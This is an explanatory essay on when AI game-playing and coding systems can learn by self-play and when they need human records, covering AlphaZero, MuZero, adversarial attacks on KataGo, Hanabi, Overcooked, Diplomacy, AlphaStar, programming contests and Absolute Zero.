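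The hours in the table are also a bit misleading, because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Its nine hours of chess training would take about five years on one chip. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. A closed loop makes it possible, though expensive, to collect this much experience, which nobody could do by playing against people.

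Silver and colleagues also looked at the twelve openings that human players use most often in a large online database. AlphaZero discovered all of them and played each one frequently at some stage of its training. People took centuries to develop this knowledge, but it can be learned from the rules alone.

Human designers still built the network to suit a grid-shaped board and matched the search noise to the usual number of legal moves in each game. Neither choice gave the program information about what good play looks like. The learning method works for all three games, but each game needs its own network, trained from scratch. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

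### MuZero and the rules inside the planner

AlphaZero's search relies on the exact rules of the game to work out which position follows a move, whether the game is over and how to score the result. In many other tasks, a planner doesn't have exact rules to work from. For example, an engineer can't write down the complete rules for how a company's customers will react to a new invoice.

MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, plans without the rules. One learned function turns the position into a list of numbers. A second predicts how a move would change that list and what reward would follow, and a third produces move probabilities and a value. The tree search runs on these lists alone. Training compares the predictions with the moves, search results and rewards from games MuZero played. The lists don't have to describe a recognisable board, as long as the predictions are good.

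A separate program still applied the rules. It listed the legal moves in the actual position, played the one MuZero chose and reported the winner. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero's method couldn't have handled without an exact simulator to search in.

MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it still needed an environment that responded to its moves and scored the results. It could make millions of mistakes while learning what moves do, since a lost game used up only computing time. A program that learned invoicing by trial and error couldn't make mistakes so freely, because they would affect real customers.

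### Why the opponent's habits don't matter

Self-play doesn't show a program how people play. The program might become very good at beating itself and then lose to a person who tries an unusual strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, there is a mathematical reason to hope that this can be avoided.

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Suppose each player has a finite list of complete strategies, where a complete strategy says what to do in every situation that could come up. The table *A* gives the first player's payoff for every pair of strategies. The first player chooses among hers with probabilities *x*, and the second among his with probabilities *y*. Then

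$$\max_x\min_y\,x^{\top}Ay \;=\; \min_y\max_x\,x^{\top}Ay \;=\; V$$

On the left, the first player picks the mixture with the best worst-case average payoff. It guarantees her at least *V* on average, even if the second player knows her probabilities and chooses the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player does the same, which limits her average payoff to at most *V*. By the theorem, these two bounds are equal. Every number in *A* comes from the rules, so *V* and the strategies that guarantee it depend only on the rules, not on how anyone has played.

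Chess and Go are simpler than games in general, because both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. An optimal player never needs to randomise, and her best move depends only on the current position and any history the rules refer to, such as repeated positions. If she plays each colour equally often, she can't lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests. With a partner or a third player, a good choice can depend on the conventions the others follow.

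An unbeatable strategy can also do worse than another strategy against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the unbeatable strategy is to choose among the three gestures at random, each a third of the time. Against a child who always chooses rock, it breaks even on average, while a player who had noticed the habit would play paper and win every round. Records of an opponent's habits can help a player win by more, but a player who only wants to avoid losing on average doesn't need them.

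The theorem shows that an unbeatable strategy exists, but not that self-play will find it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, self-play can fail if each new version of a program is trained only to beat the latest one. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version always beats the previous one, so a chart of those wins would suggest endless progress even though the program never becomes harder to beat.

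If each new version instead plays the best response to the whole history of past versions, and moves on to the next gesture when two responses are equally good, the sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock. The current gesture still cycles, in blocks of three, but the proportions in the history settle near one third each. After 300 rounds, the history contains 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors, and a player who picks at random from it is very close to unbeatable. Game theorists call this method fictitious play, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

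AlphaZero trains by playing its latest network against itself, and no theorem guarantees that this will converge on unbeatable play. In practice, most improvements in Go seem to help against nearly every opponent, so a newer version is usually stronger overall. Cycles, in which version A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, could still exist in parts of the game that self-play rarely reaches.

### The adversaries that beat KataGo

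KataGo uses AlphaZero's basic method with many refinements. Jang said on Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo's creator, David Wu, had cut the computing power needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang also said that most Go players who practise against a computer now use KataGo.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo running at settings that make it much stronger than any human player. They didn't win by playing Go well, since even amateurs can beat them. KataGo in turn beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

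In the most effective attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped chain of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the chain from outside. KataGo's network evaluates the chain as safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. The attack also works against other superhuman Go programs without retraining the adversary. Human experts who studied it could consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

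Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, published in 2024 by several of the same researchers, tested three defences. The first trained on attack positions set up by hand, and the second had attacker and defender take turns to improve over many rounds. The third replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

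KataGo, which had only ever played itself, lost to a program that learned its attack in a closed loop with the same rules and scoring. The loss therefore doesn't show that KataGo needed experience of the world. A player can work out from the board whether a ring of stones will die, without knowing anything else about the world.

KataGo's training didn't cover enough of the game. It trained on games between versions of itself, which hardly ever build such rings, so it wasn't penalized for misjudging them. The scoring rule would have scored every such loss correctly if those games had come up. But a full-sized Go board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and any training run will include only a tiny fraction of them. The minimax guarantee applies to a strategy that handles every position an opponent can bring about, while KataGo handles the positions that tend to arise in its own games and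 whatever others its network can generalize to.

The failed defences suggest that more examples alone don't solve the problem. After training on many rings, KataGo still hadn't learned a general way to tell when one is in danger, and a new adversary could find a ring different enough to beat it. People seem to learn the general idea from a handful of games, which may be because they already have the concept of a surrounded group and can count a ring's remaining free points one by one. If so, KataGo does worse than people here partly because of how its network generalises. Records of human games might not fix this, because rings like these are rare in them too.

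Human opponents could still have been a practical source of unusual games. People who play against a public Go program every day will eventually try things it would never try against itself, and their games could be added to its training data. Wang and colleagues generated such games by computer instead, which required training a second program that was good only at beating the first.

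## Games in which good play depends on other people

KataGo could in principle have learned to answer the ring attack from the rules of Go alone. Other games have equally complete rules, but good play in them also depends on the habits of the other players, which can't be learned from the rules.

Suppose two players each choose A or B without talking. Both get 1 point if their choices match and nothing if they don't. Suppose also that 90% of people choose B out of habit.

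A program practises this game against a copy of itself. If the copy currently chooses B with probability *p*, choosing B earns *p* points on average and choosing A earns 1 − *p*. If *p* happens to start at 0.51, B pays slightly better, so training raises *p*. B then pays better still, and soon both copies always choose B. If *p* starts at 0.49, both end up always choosing A. The two outcomes have the same perfect training score, and a random start leads to each with equal chance. With people, a program that settled on B averages 0.9 and one that settled on A averages 0.1, so over many training runs self-play averages

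$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1=0.5$$

A program that has seen people play chooses B and earns 0.9. More computing power can't close this gap, because self-play has already reached a perfect score and has no errors left to correct.

Very few human records would be enough. A program that watches one person and copies her choice from then on averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 with other people. If it watches three and follows the majority, it averages 0.88. When the same two players meet repeatedly, live experience can replace the records. The program copies its partner's last choice and matches her from the second round on, provided she doesn't switch. (If she is copying the program in the same way, they can swap choices forever and never match.)

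The minimax guarantee covers only players with opposed interests, so it doesn't help here. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program takes a branch that guarantees it 3 points, and a mistake by the human raises that to 7. In the cooperative game, the program takes a branch where good play by both would earn 8 points, but a mistake by the human leaves them with 1.

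### Hanabi and Other-Play

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to play cards of five colours in the right order, for at most 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. Hints are limited, and each one points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Regular partners develop conventions, so that a hint about blue cards might also mean "play your newest card".

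Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a leading self-play method to train twelve programs, three from each of four network designs, with different random starts. The programs averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, the first program used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner responded by playing its second card.

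Their remedy uses no human data. Swapping two colours throughout Hanabi leaves the rules unchanged, so Other-Play relabels the colours at random for each player in every training game. A convention about "the fifth colour" can't survive this, because the two players no longer agree on which colour is fifth. The program looks for the strategy π that achieves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

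where *J* is the average score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set Φ. The average score between separately trained programs rose from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting which of its own cards a player could safely play or discard, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a published self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play program averaged 20.99 with versions of itself started from different random settings, so programs can play well with each other and still play poorly with people.

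Other-Play would not help in the game of A and B. Swapping those labels also leaves the rules unchanged, so the method has no basis for preferring B, and every strategy scores 0.5. Other-Play helps when players have an option that lets them avoid an arbitrary choice. Hu and colleagues give the example of two strangers who must pull the same one of ten levers to earn a reward. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match once in nine tries, but both can easily single out the tenth. Hanabi's rules distinguish between ranks but not between colours. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play programs tend to use a hint about a card's rank to mean that the partner should play it.

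### Cooking with a partner

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test the use of human game records directly. In the game, two cooks share a small kitchen and a single score. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it to a serving counter. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network on half of the games to imitate a human cook. They then trained a program by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner.

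Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of program. The program trained with an imitation of a human player scored significantly higher than one trained by self-play and one trained in a population of programs. It scored higher than both in three of the five kitchens, and about the same as the better of the two in the others.

The recordings of play suggest why. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually went only one way round for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other. The differences were smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the program.

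The imitation was crude, and sometimes kept walking into an obstacle until a hand-written rule made it move at random. The program may therefore have benefited from practising with a more erratic partner, whether or not that partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

### Varied partners in place of human records

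In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 Overcooked programs by self-play from different random starts, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new program to play with these 96 fixed partners. The different starts led the partners to adopt different conventions, and including the less-trained versions gave the new program practice with unskilled partners. In a study with 114 people, the new program scored significantly higher than programs trained by self-play, in a population of learning programs, or with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred it.

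When the researchers left out the early versions, deliveries with a network that imitated human players fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game.

This is strong evidence that a cooperative program doesn't always need records of human play, though it has two limits. The rival program trained with a partner that imitated humans, and that partner had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so Strouse and colleagues' program outperformed one that relied on little human data. The researchers also chose programs for the human study partly by testing them with a network trained on human games.

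Training with varied partners prepares a program to adapt to a new partner during play. If some training partners go clockwise and others anticlockwise, the program can't do well by always choosing one direction, so it has to watch and follow. This corresponds to copying the partner's last choice in the repeated game of A and B. It works in a kitchen because a partner's direction is visible within seconds and a collision does little harm. In a single round of A and B, the program has nothing to watch before it chooses, and training with even a thousand varied partners wouldn't teach it that most people choose B.

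The training partners also have to resemble the people the program will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who likes making tomato soup. A program trained by Strouse's method added onions to the tomato soups, which made them worthless. All its fully trained partners had made onion soup, because it scored highest. The paper recommends adding partners with other preferences. A designer can do this without recordings of people, but has to be able to guess what people might want.

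A program trained with deliberately different conventions can do very well in a small Overcooked kitchen. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four programs in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the program trained this way beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, and the margin was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) focuses on adapting during play, using a transformer that responds to a new partner based on their interaction so far. Both studies used Overcooked, where the kitchens are small and a partner's habits show quickly.

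### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a much harder case. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit usually needs support from another unit, often another player's, to win a battle, and the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Allies therefore have to agree on who attacks and who supports. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages and have to infer each other's plans from moves.

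Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They started with a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules as the full game. DORA won 87 percent of 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

They then trained DORA on the seven-player game. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equal players average 14.3 percent. DORA averaged 11.0 percent against six copies of SearchBot, a program built from human games. One SearchBot against six copies of DORA averaged 1.1 percent. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly against each other, averaging 7.5 and 3.2 percent when each faced six copies of the other.

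Each training run seems to have settled on its own way of cooperating, so a lone outsider can't find allies among players who cooperate differently. Lack of skill would not explain this pattern, since SearchBot did so badly among DORAs.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for leaving human play. They trained a network τ to imitate human games, then had each simulated player choose a policy π that maximises

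$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\tau]$$

Here *u* is the expected score given what the others do, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as the one that keeps a language model near its reference model. If the expected score *Q*(*a*) of each action *a* is fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

In a made-up example, people choose the second of two ways to arrange an attack 90 percent of the time. If both are equally good, the program does the same, whatever the value of λ. If the first is worth 0.05 more, the program chooses it 15 percent of the time with λ = 0.1 and 94 percent with λ = 0.01. With the penalty, the program therefore matches people's choices when the options are equally good, but favors a less common option if its advantage is large enough.

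The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. It therefore treats the others as playing fairly like humans and looks for a strong reply.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. All four programs played 50 games:

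| Program | Use of human games in training | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to imitated humans | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% |

The standard errors are three to four points, so the tournament doesn't reliably separate Diplodocus from BRBot, but DORA is clearly behind. Starting self-play from networks trained on human games wasn't enough either. With no penalty, the program drifted away from human moves and scored 15 percent in a mixed group of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 percent.

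Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), played the full game, including private messages. Its developers had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of them with dialogue, and 12.9 million messages in all. Cicero uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, and plans its own move with networks trained by self-play under a similar penalty. A language model, pretrained on internet text and then trained on the Diplomacy messages, turns the plan into messages, and filters remove bad ones. In 40 anonymous league games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

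Self-play alone would almost certainly not have taught a Diplomacy program English. Two copies of the program can invent any code that works between them, and the game's rules don't define English sentences such as "Could you support me into Bulgaria?"

### What AlphaStar took from human replays

StarCraft II looks like a counterexample, because it is a two-player competitive game and DeepMind's AlphaStar still learned from people. Players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind explained in January 2019 that AlphaStar first learned the basic strategies by imitating anonymised human games. At that stage it already won 95 percent of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent. It then trained in a league of competing programs, which started only from agents trained on human games, according to DeepMind's October announcement. The final version ranked above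 99.8 percent of active players.

AlphaStar used human games mainly to help with exploration. A player who gives random orders will hardly ever gather resources, put up the right buildings and train an army in a sensible sequence, so she never learns that the sequence wins. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* calls the discovery of new strategies "intractable with naive self-play exploration methods". AlphaStar also had a penalty for straying from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues say that such penalties had typically served to make learning more efficient and to aid exploration, whereas theirs was meant to model people and coordinate with them.

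Better search can replace human game records used for exploration. Diplomacy often allows more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders on one turn, and earlier programs relied on human games to find sensible ones. DORA instead started with orders that already looked good, picked a location on the map, and randomly changed the orders of nearby units. This was enough to beat top players in the two-player version, but in the seven-player game DORA couldn't use the same search to learn which conventions people follow.

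### Whether separate solutions can be combined

Good play depends on other people when good strategies that players worked out separately can fail once those players meet. In a two-player zero-sum game, such strategies still work, because a minimax strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. But suppose two players score only when they choose the same letter, A or B. "Always A" and "always B" are both perfect solutions if the players share one, but a player who learned "always A" earns nothing with a partner who learned "always B".

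Self-play can sometimes be enough to learn good play even when a game has more than two players or requires cooperation. It has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker. If the rules of a cooperative game leave only one good way to cooperate, two programs can each find it independently.

Developers can partly test whether good play in a game depends on other people, without involving any, by training a program twice and having the two versions play with each other. Separately trained programs scored poorly together in Hanabi and Diplomacy because they had learned different conventions, which the rules don't fix. A high score is less informative, because both versions may have learned a convention that people don't use.

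When a game depends on conventions, the kind of human information a program needs varies. Game records were enough to train Diplodocus and Cicero, because thousands of Diplomacy players share the same habits and a website had stored their games. To learn the habits of one person or a small group, such as the accountant's rounding, a program may need live experience.

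## Competitive programming judged by running tests

A contest programmer gets a complete problem statement and doesn't have to learn anybody's habits. She submits a program, and a computer checks whether it is right. In a simple problem, her program might have two seconds to count the pairs that add up to zero in a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers. The obvious program checks every pair. The longest list has about 20 billion pairs, so at a billion checks a second the program takes 20 seconds and fails, even though its answers are correct. A faster program reads the list once and keeps a tally of how often it has seen each number. When it reaches a 5, it adds the number of −5s seen so far to its count of pairs.

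The judging computer runs each submitted program on a set of hidden test inputs with known answers, and checks the output, running time and memory use. People write the problem statement and the tests beforehand, but nobody has to look at the program, so the feedback loop is closed.

Contests differ in how much feedback they give. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two best-known contests. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, a program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, divides each 100-point problem into subtasks with different limits. The slow pair-counting program could earn points on a subtask with at most 2,000 numbers, because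 they form only about 2 million pairs. IOI contestants can each submit up to 50 programs per problem.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A common way to train a language model on such verdicts is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of *G* programs for the same problem, and each gets a reward *r*, for instance 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

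$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*A*ᵢ is the advantage of program *i*, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose 2 of 8 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the two passing answers more likely, including the reasoning before the code, and every token of the other six less likely. A cap on how much one update can change a token's probability keeps a single lucky pass from changing the model too much.

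Developers use the group average as the expected score and subtract it from each reward, which makes rare successes count for more. If only one of the eight programs passes, its advantage is +2.65.

If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass. How often a group contains both passes and failures depends on the chance that a single attempt passes:

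| Chance that one attempt passes | Groups of 8 with both passes and failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA used 64 problems in each training step, with a group of 16 attempts at each problem. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, about one of the 64 groups would contain a success and so be useful for training. At one in a million, a useful group would turn up about once in a thousand steps.

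A network with random settings is much worse off than that. If it picks each character evenly from the 95 on an English keyboard, its chance of typing one particular 30-character program is about 1 in 10⁵⁹, and contest solutions are usually far longer. It also can't read the problem. Contest authors write their statements in English or another human language, and a model can't learn what "pairs that add up to zero" means just by running code. The model therefore learns the language of the tasks from human records, which also make its first successes possible.

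### How much practice added to imitation

Ficek and colleagues measured the effect of practice on a model that already knew a good deal. They started from Nemotron-3-Nano, a language model with 30 billion parameters. In one stage, it learned to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions, which another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had written for human contest problems. In another stage, it practised with GRPO on 2,847 problems and received a reward of 1 only for full marks. They tested each version on the IOI problems of 2025, with one attempt at each problem:

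| Training | Share of IOI 2025 points |
|---|---|
| Before contest training | 21.7% |
| Practice only, 30 steps | 24.9% |
| Imitation only | 46.7% |
| Imitation, then practice | 48.5% |

So practice works without imitation, but in this experiment it added about 3 points, compared with 25 from imitation. Ficek and colleagues suggest the effect was small because the model learns only from problems where some of its attempts pass and others fail, and because each answer, which can run to 255,000 tokens, gets only a single pass or fail.

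The comparison between the two methods is uneven because the practice runs were short and the imitation data came from a stronger model. That model was trained on human text and probably also practiced with verifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 25 points ultimately came from people.

Ficek and colleagues also left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, so human text influenced training through the starting model and the problems.

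### Contest results from 2022 to 2025

According to Ficek and colleagues, DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was trained on contest problems and wrote a large number of programs, which it then filtered and grouped by behavior. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the company's system for the 2024 IOI, which combined reinforcement learning focused on coding with a hand-built procedure for producing and choosing submissions. That system just missed a bronze medal and landed in the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI's later model o3 passed the gold threshold within the official submission limit.

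At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 human participants. A few weeks later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the models had the same five hours and the same problem documents as the students, and that the official ICPC judge evaluated their programs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the problems, which it described as gold-medal level. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access.

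The Japanese site AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, which set one optimisation problem and score each program on how good its answers are. Nobody expects a perfect answer. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the 2025 final with about 1.81 trillion points after ten hours. OpenAI's model came second with 1.65 trillion, about 9.5 percent behind when measured against its own score.

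In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, by the company's own account. The problem was about a factory with machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. A program had to decide which ones to upgrade and in what order. The agent called two commercial language models 4,773 times, wrote and tested many programs in parallel, and summarised what had worked before trying again. The whole run cost about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because it seemed to need insight from experiments. After reading the logs, he still thought people reasoned more accurately about part of it, but the agent had tried so many variations that it found a method he hadn't anticipated. (It wasn't winning regularly. Its rating across contests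 put it around 66th among active users.)

AtCoder's heuristic problems resemble industrial work such as production planning and delivery routing, but the apple factory exists only as a set of rules. Its machines never break, no supplier is late, and the problem statement defines exactly how a plan is scored. The agent could therefore learn everything it needed about the factory by simulating it.

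### The finals of 2026

OpenAI sponsored AtCoder's World Tour Finals in July 2026 and also competed as an exhibition entrant. For the heuristic division, one of two, the organisers chose a problem designed to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. The competitive programmer Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

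Contestants in the algorithm division must find exact solutions to hard mathematical problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all of them for the full 8,300. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300, and none of them solved the third or fifth problem. A year earlier, OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to enter the division.

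Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the livestream. It had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let it use more computing power during the contest. It typically solved every problem from older contests in under an hour, but in this one it had failed to solve two problems after two hours and several attempts. It solved one after about three hours and the other later in the seven-hour contest. Minaiev said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier. He was describing his own company's product, but the scores come from a contest with a public judge, as The Decoder reported.

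At the IOI in August, Ficek and colleagues ran a larger NVIDIA model on the new problems while the contest was under way. They report a score of 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also given in People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The NVIDIA result is unofficial, and the organisers didn't supervise the run. The team says it kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it used up to 760 high-end graphics processors at once, which the contestants didn't have.

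Much of the score came from repeated trial and error within the contest. For each problem, the system wrote up to 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from each other. It then used the subtask scores and some of the earlier programs to write the next batch. In the fifth and last round, it wrote up to 1,000 programs. To choose among them, the model wrote programs that generate test inputs and ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs. On the 2025 problems, a simpler version of the procedure raised the larger model's average from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. The gains were much smaller on ICPC problems, probably because a pass or fail result gives less information than a list of subtask scores.

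After the contest, the team ran the simpler version five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, which is above the best human score, but its lowest score was 495.0, just under the best human score.

### What these systems took from people

The problems in these finals were new, so no system could have copied published solutions to them. But the models were trained on human records. They learned English and programming from pretraining, and NVIDIA's 22,000 practice problems, with their test cases and reference solutions, came from two decades of contests and from online platforms.

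Reliable tests were harder to get than problems. Of the 22,000 problems, Ficek and colleagues initially identified only about 4,000 with tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning. They then removed those that took more than five minutes to judge, which left 3,219 for training and validation.

Neither OpenAI's AtCoder system nor NVIDIA's IOI system visibly relied on live experience. Neither could go online during the contest, and neither needed to ask anyone what a problem meant. Both got feedback from a judge, but it depended only on the program and the tests. A contest problem is supposed to contain everything a solver needs, so it shouldn't rely on unwritten customs. A contest version of the port-number example would give the port in the problem statement.

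Programming contests select problems that people can specify completely and a computer can judge in seconds. Contest results are good evidence of how well an AI handles that kind of work, but even a perfect record is little evidence of how well it would handle tasks with neither property.

### Letting the model set its own problems

People wrote the practice problems for NVIDIA's system. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human-written problems. One language model invents problems as the proposer and tries to solve them as the solver. A Python interpreter checks both the problems and the solutions.

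Every problem comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that reverses a word and adds an exclamation mark, so that `tac` becomes `cat!`. Hiding one of the three parts gives one of three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and `tac`, and has to predict `cat!`.
- In abduction, it sees the program and `cat!`, and has to find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
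- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program. Python then tests the program on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The answer key is therefore correct by construction, without human involvement. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Induction tasks reuse earlier programs with new inputs. They are the closest of the three to contest programming and share the weakness of contest tests, since a wrong program can happen to match every hidden input-output pair.

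The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the system has the solver try each new task several times and takes its average success rate *s̄*:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar{s}=0 \text{ or } \bar{s}=1\\ 1-\bar{s} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer gets no reward when all the attempts succeed or all fail. The reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. There are also small penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers. Similarly, in GRPO, a group of attempts with identical results provides no training signal. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, just as GRPO compares attempts at the same problem.

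The rule gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver barely manages, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. A lucky guess can look the same as a real success. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess the output, a number from 1 to 8. The solver is right one time in eight. Over many such tasks, the proposer averages about 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 it gets for tasks that the solver genuinely solves half the time. The program resembles the generator that prints random bytes in Cowsik and colleagues' self-play, except that here the proposer can be rewarded for the noise.

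### Results of Absolute Zero

The system started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without it. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, then improved on problems written by people that it hadn't practised. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a collection drawn mainly from AtCoder and the practice site LeetCode, rose from 19.9 to 31.7 percent, compared with 29.0 percent for a model trained from the same starting point on 22,000 curated examples. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although it practised only on code.

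"Zero data" refers only to this last stage. The starting model's developers had already trained it on a great deal of text and code, so it could write valid Python programs when asked. How much a model gained from practice depended on its starting ability. The combined average for coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a three-billion-parameter version and by about 13 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.1, similar in size to the seven-billion-parameter version but much weaker at these tasks, gained only 3.2. People also chose Python, designed the three kinds of task and wrote the instructions for both roles.

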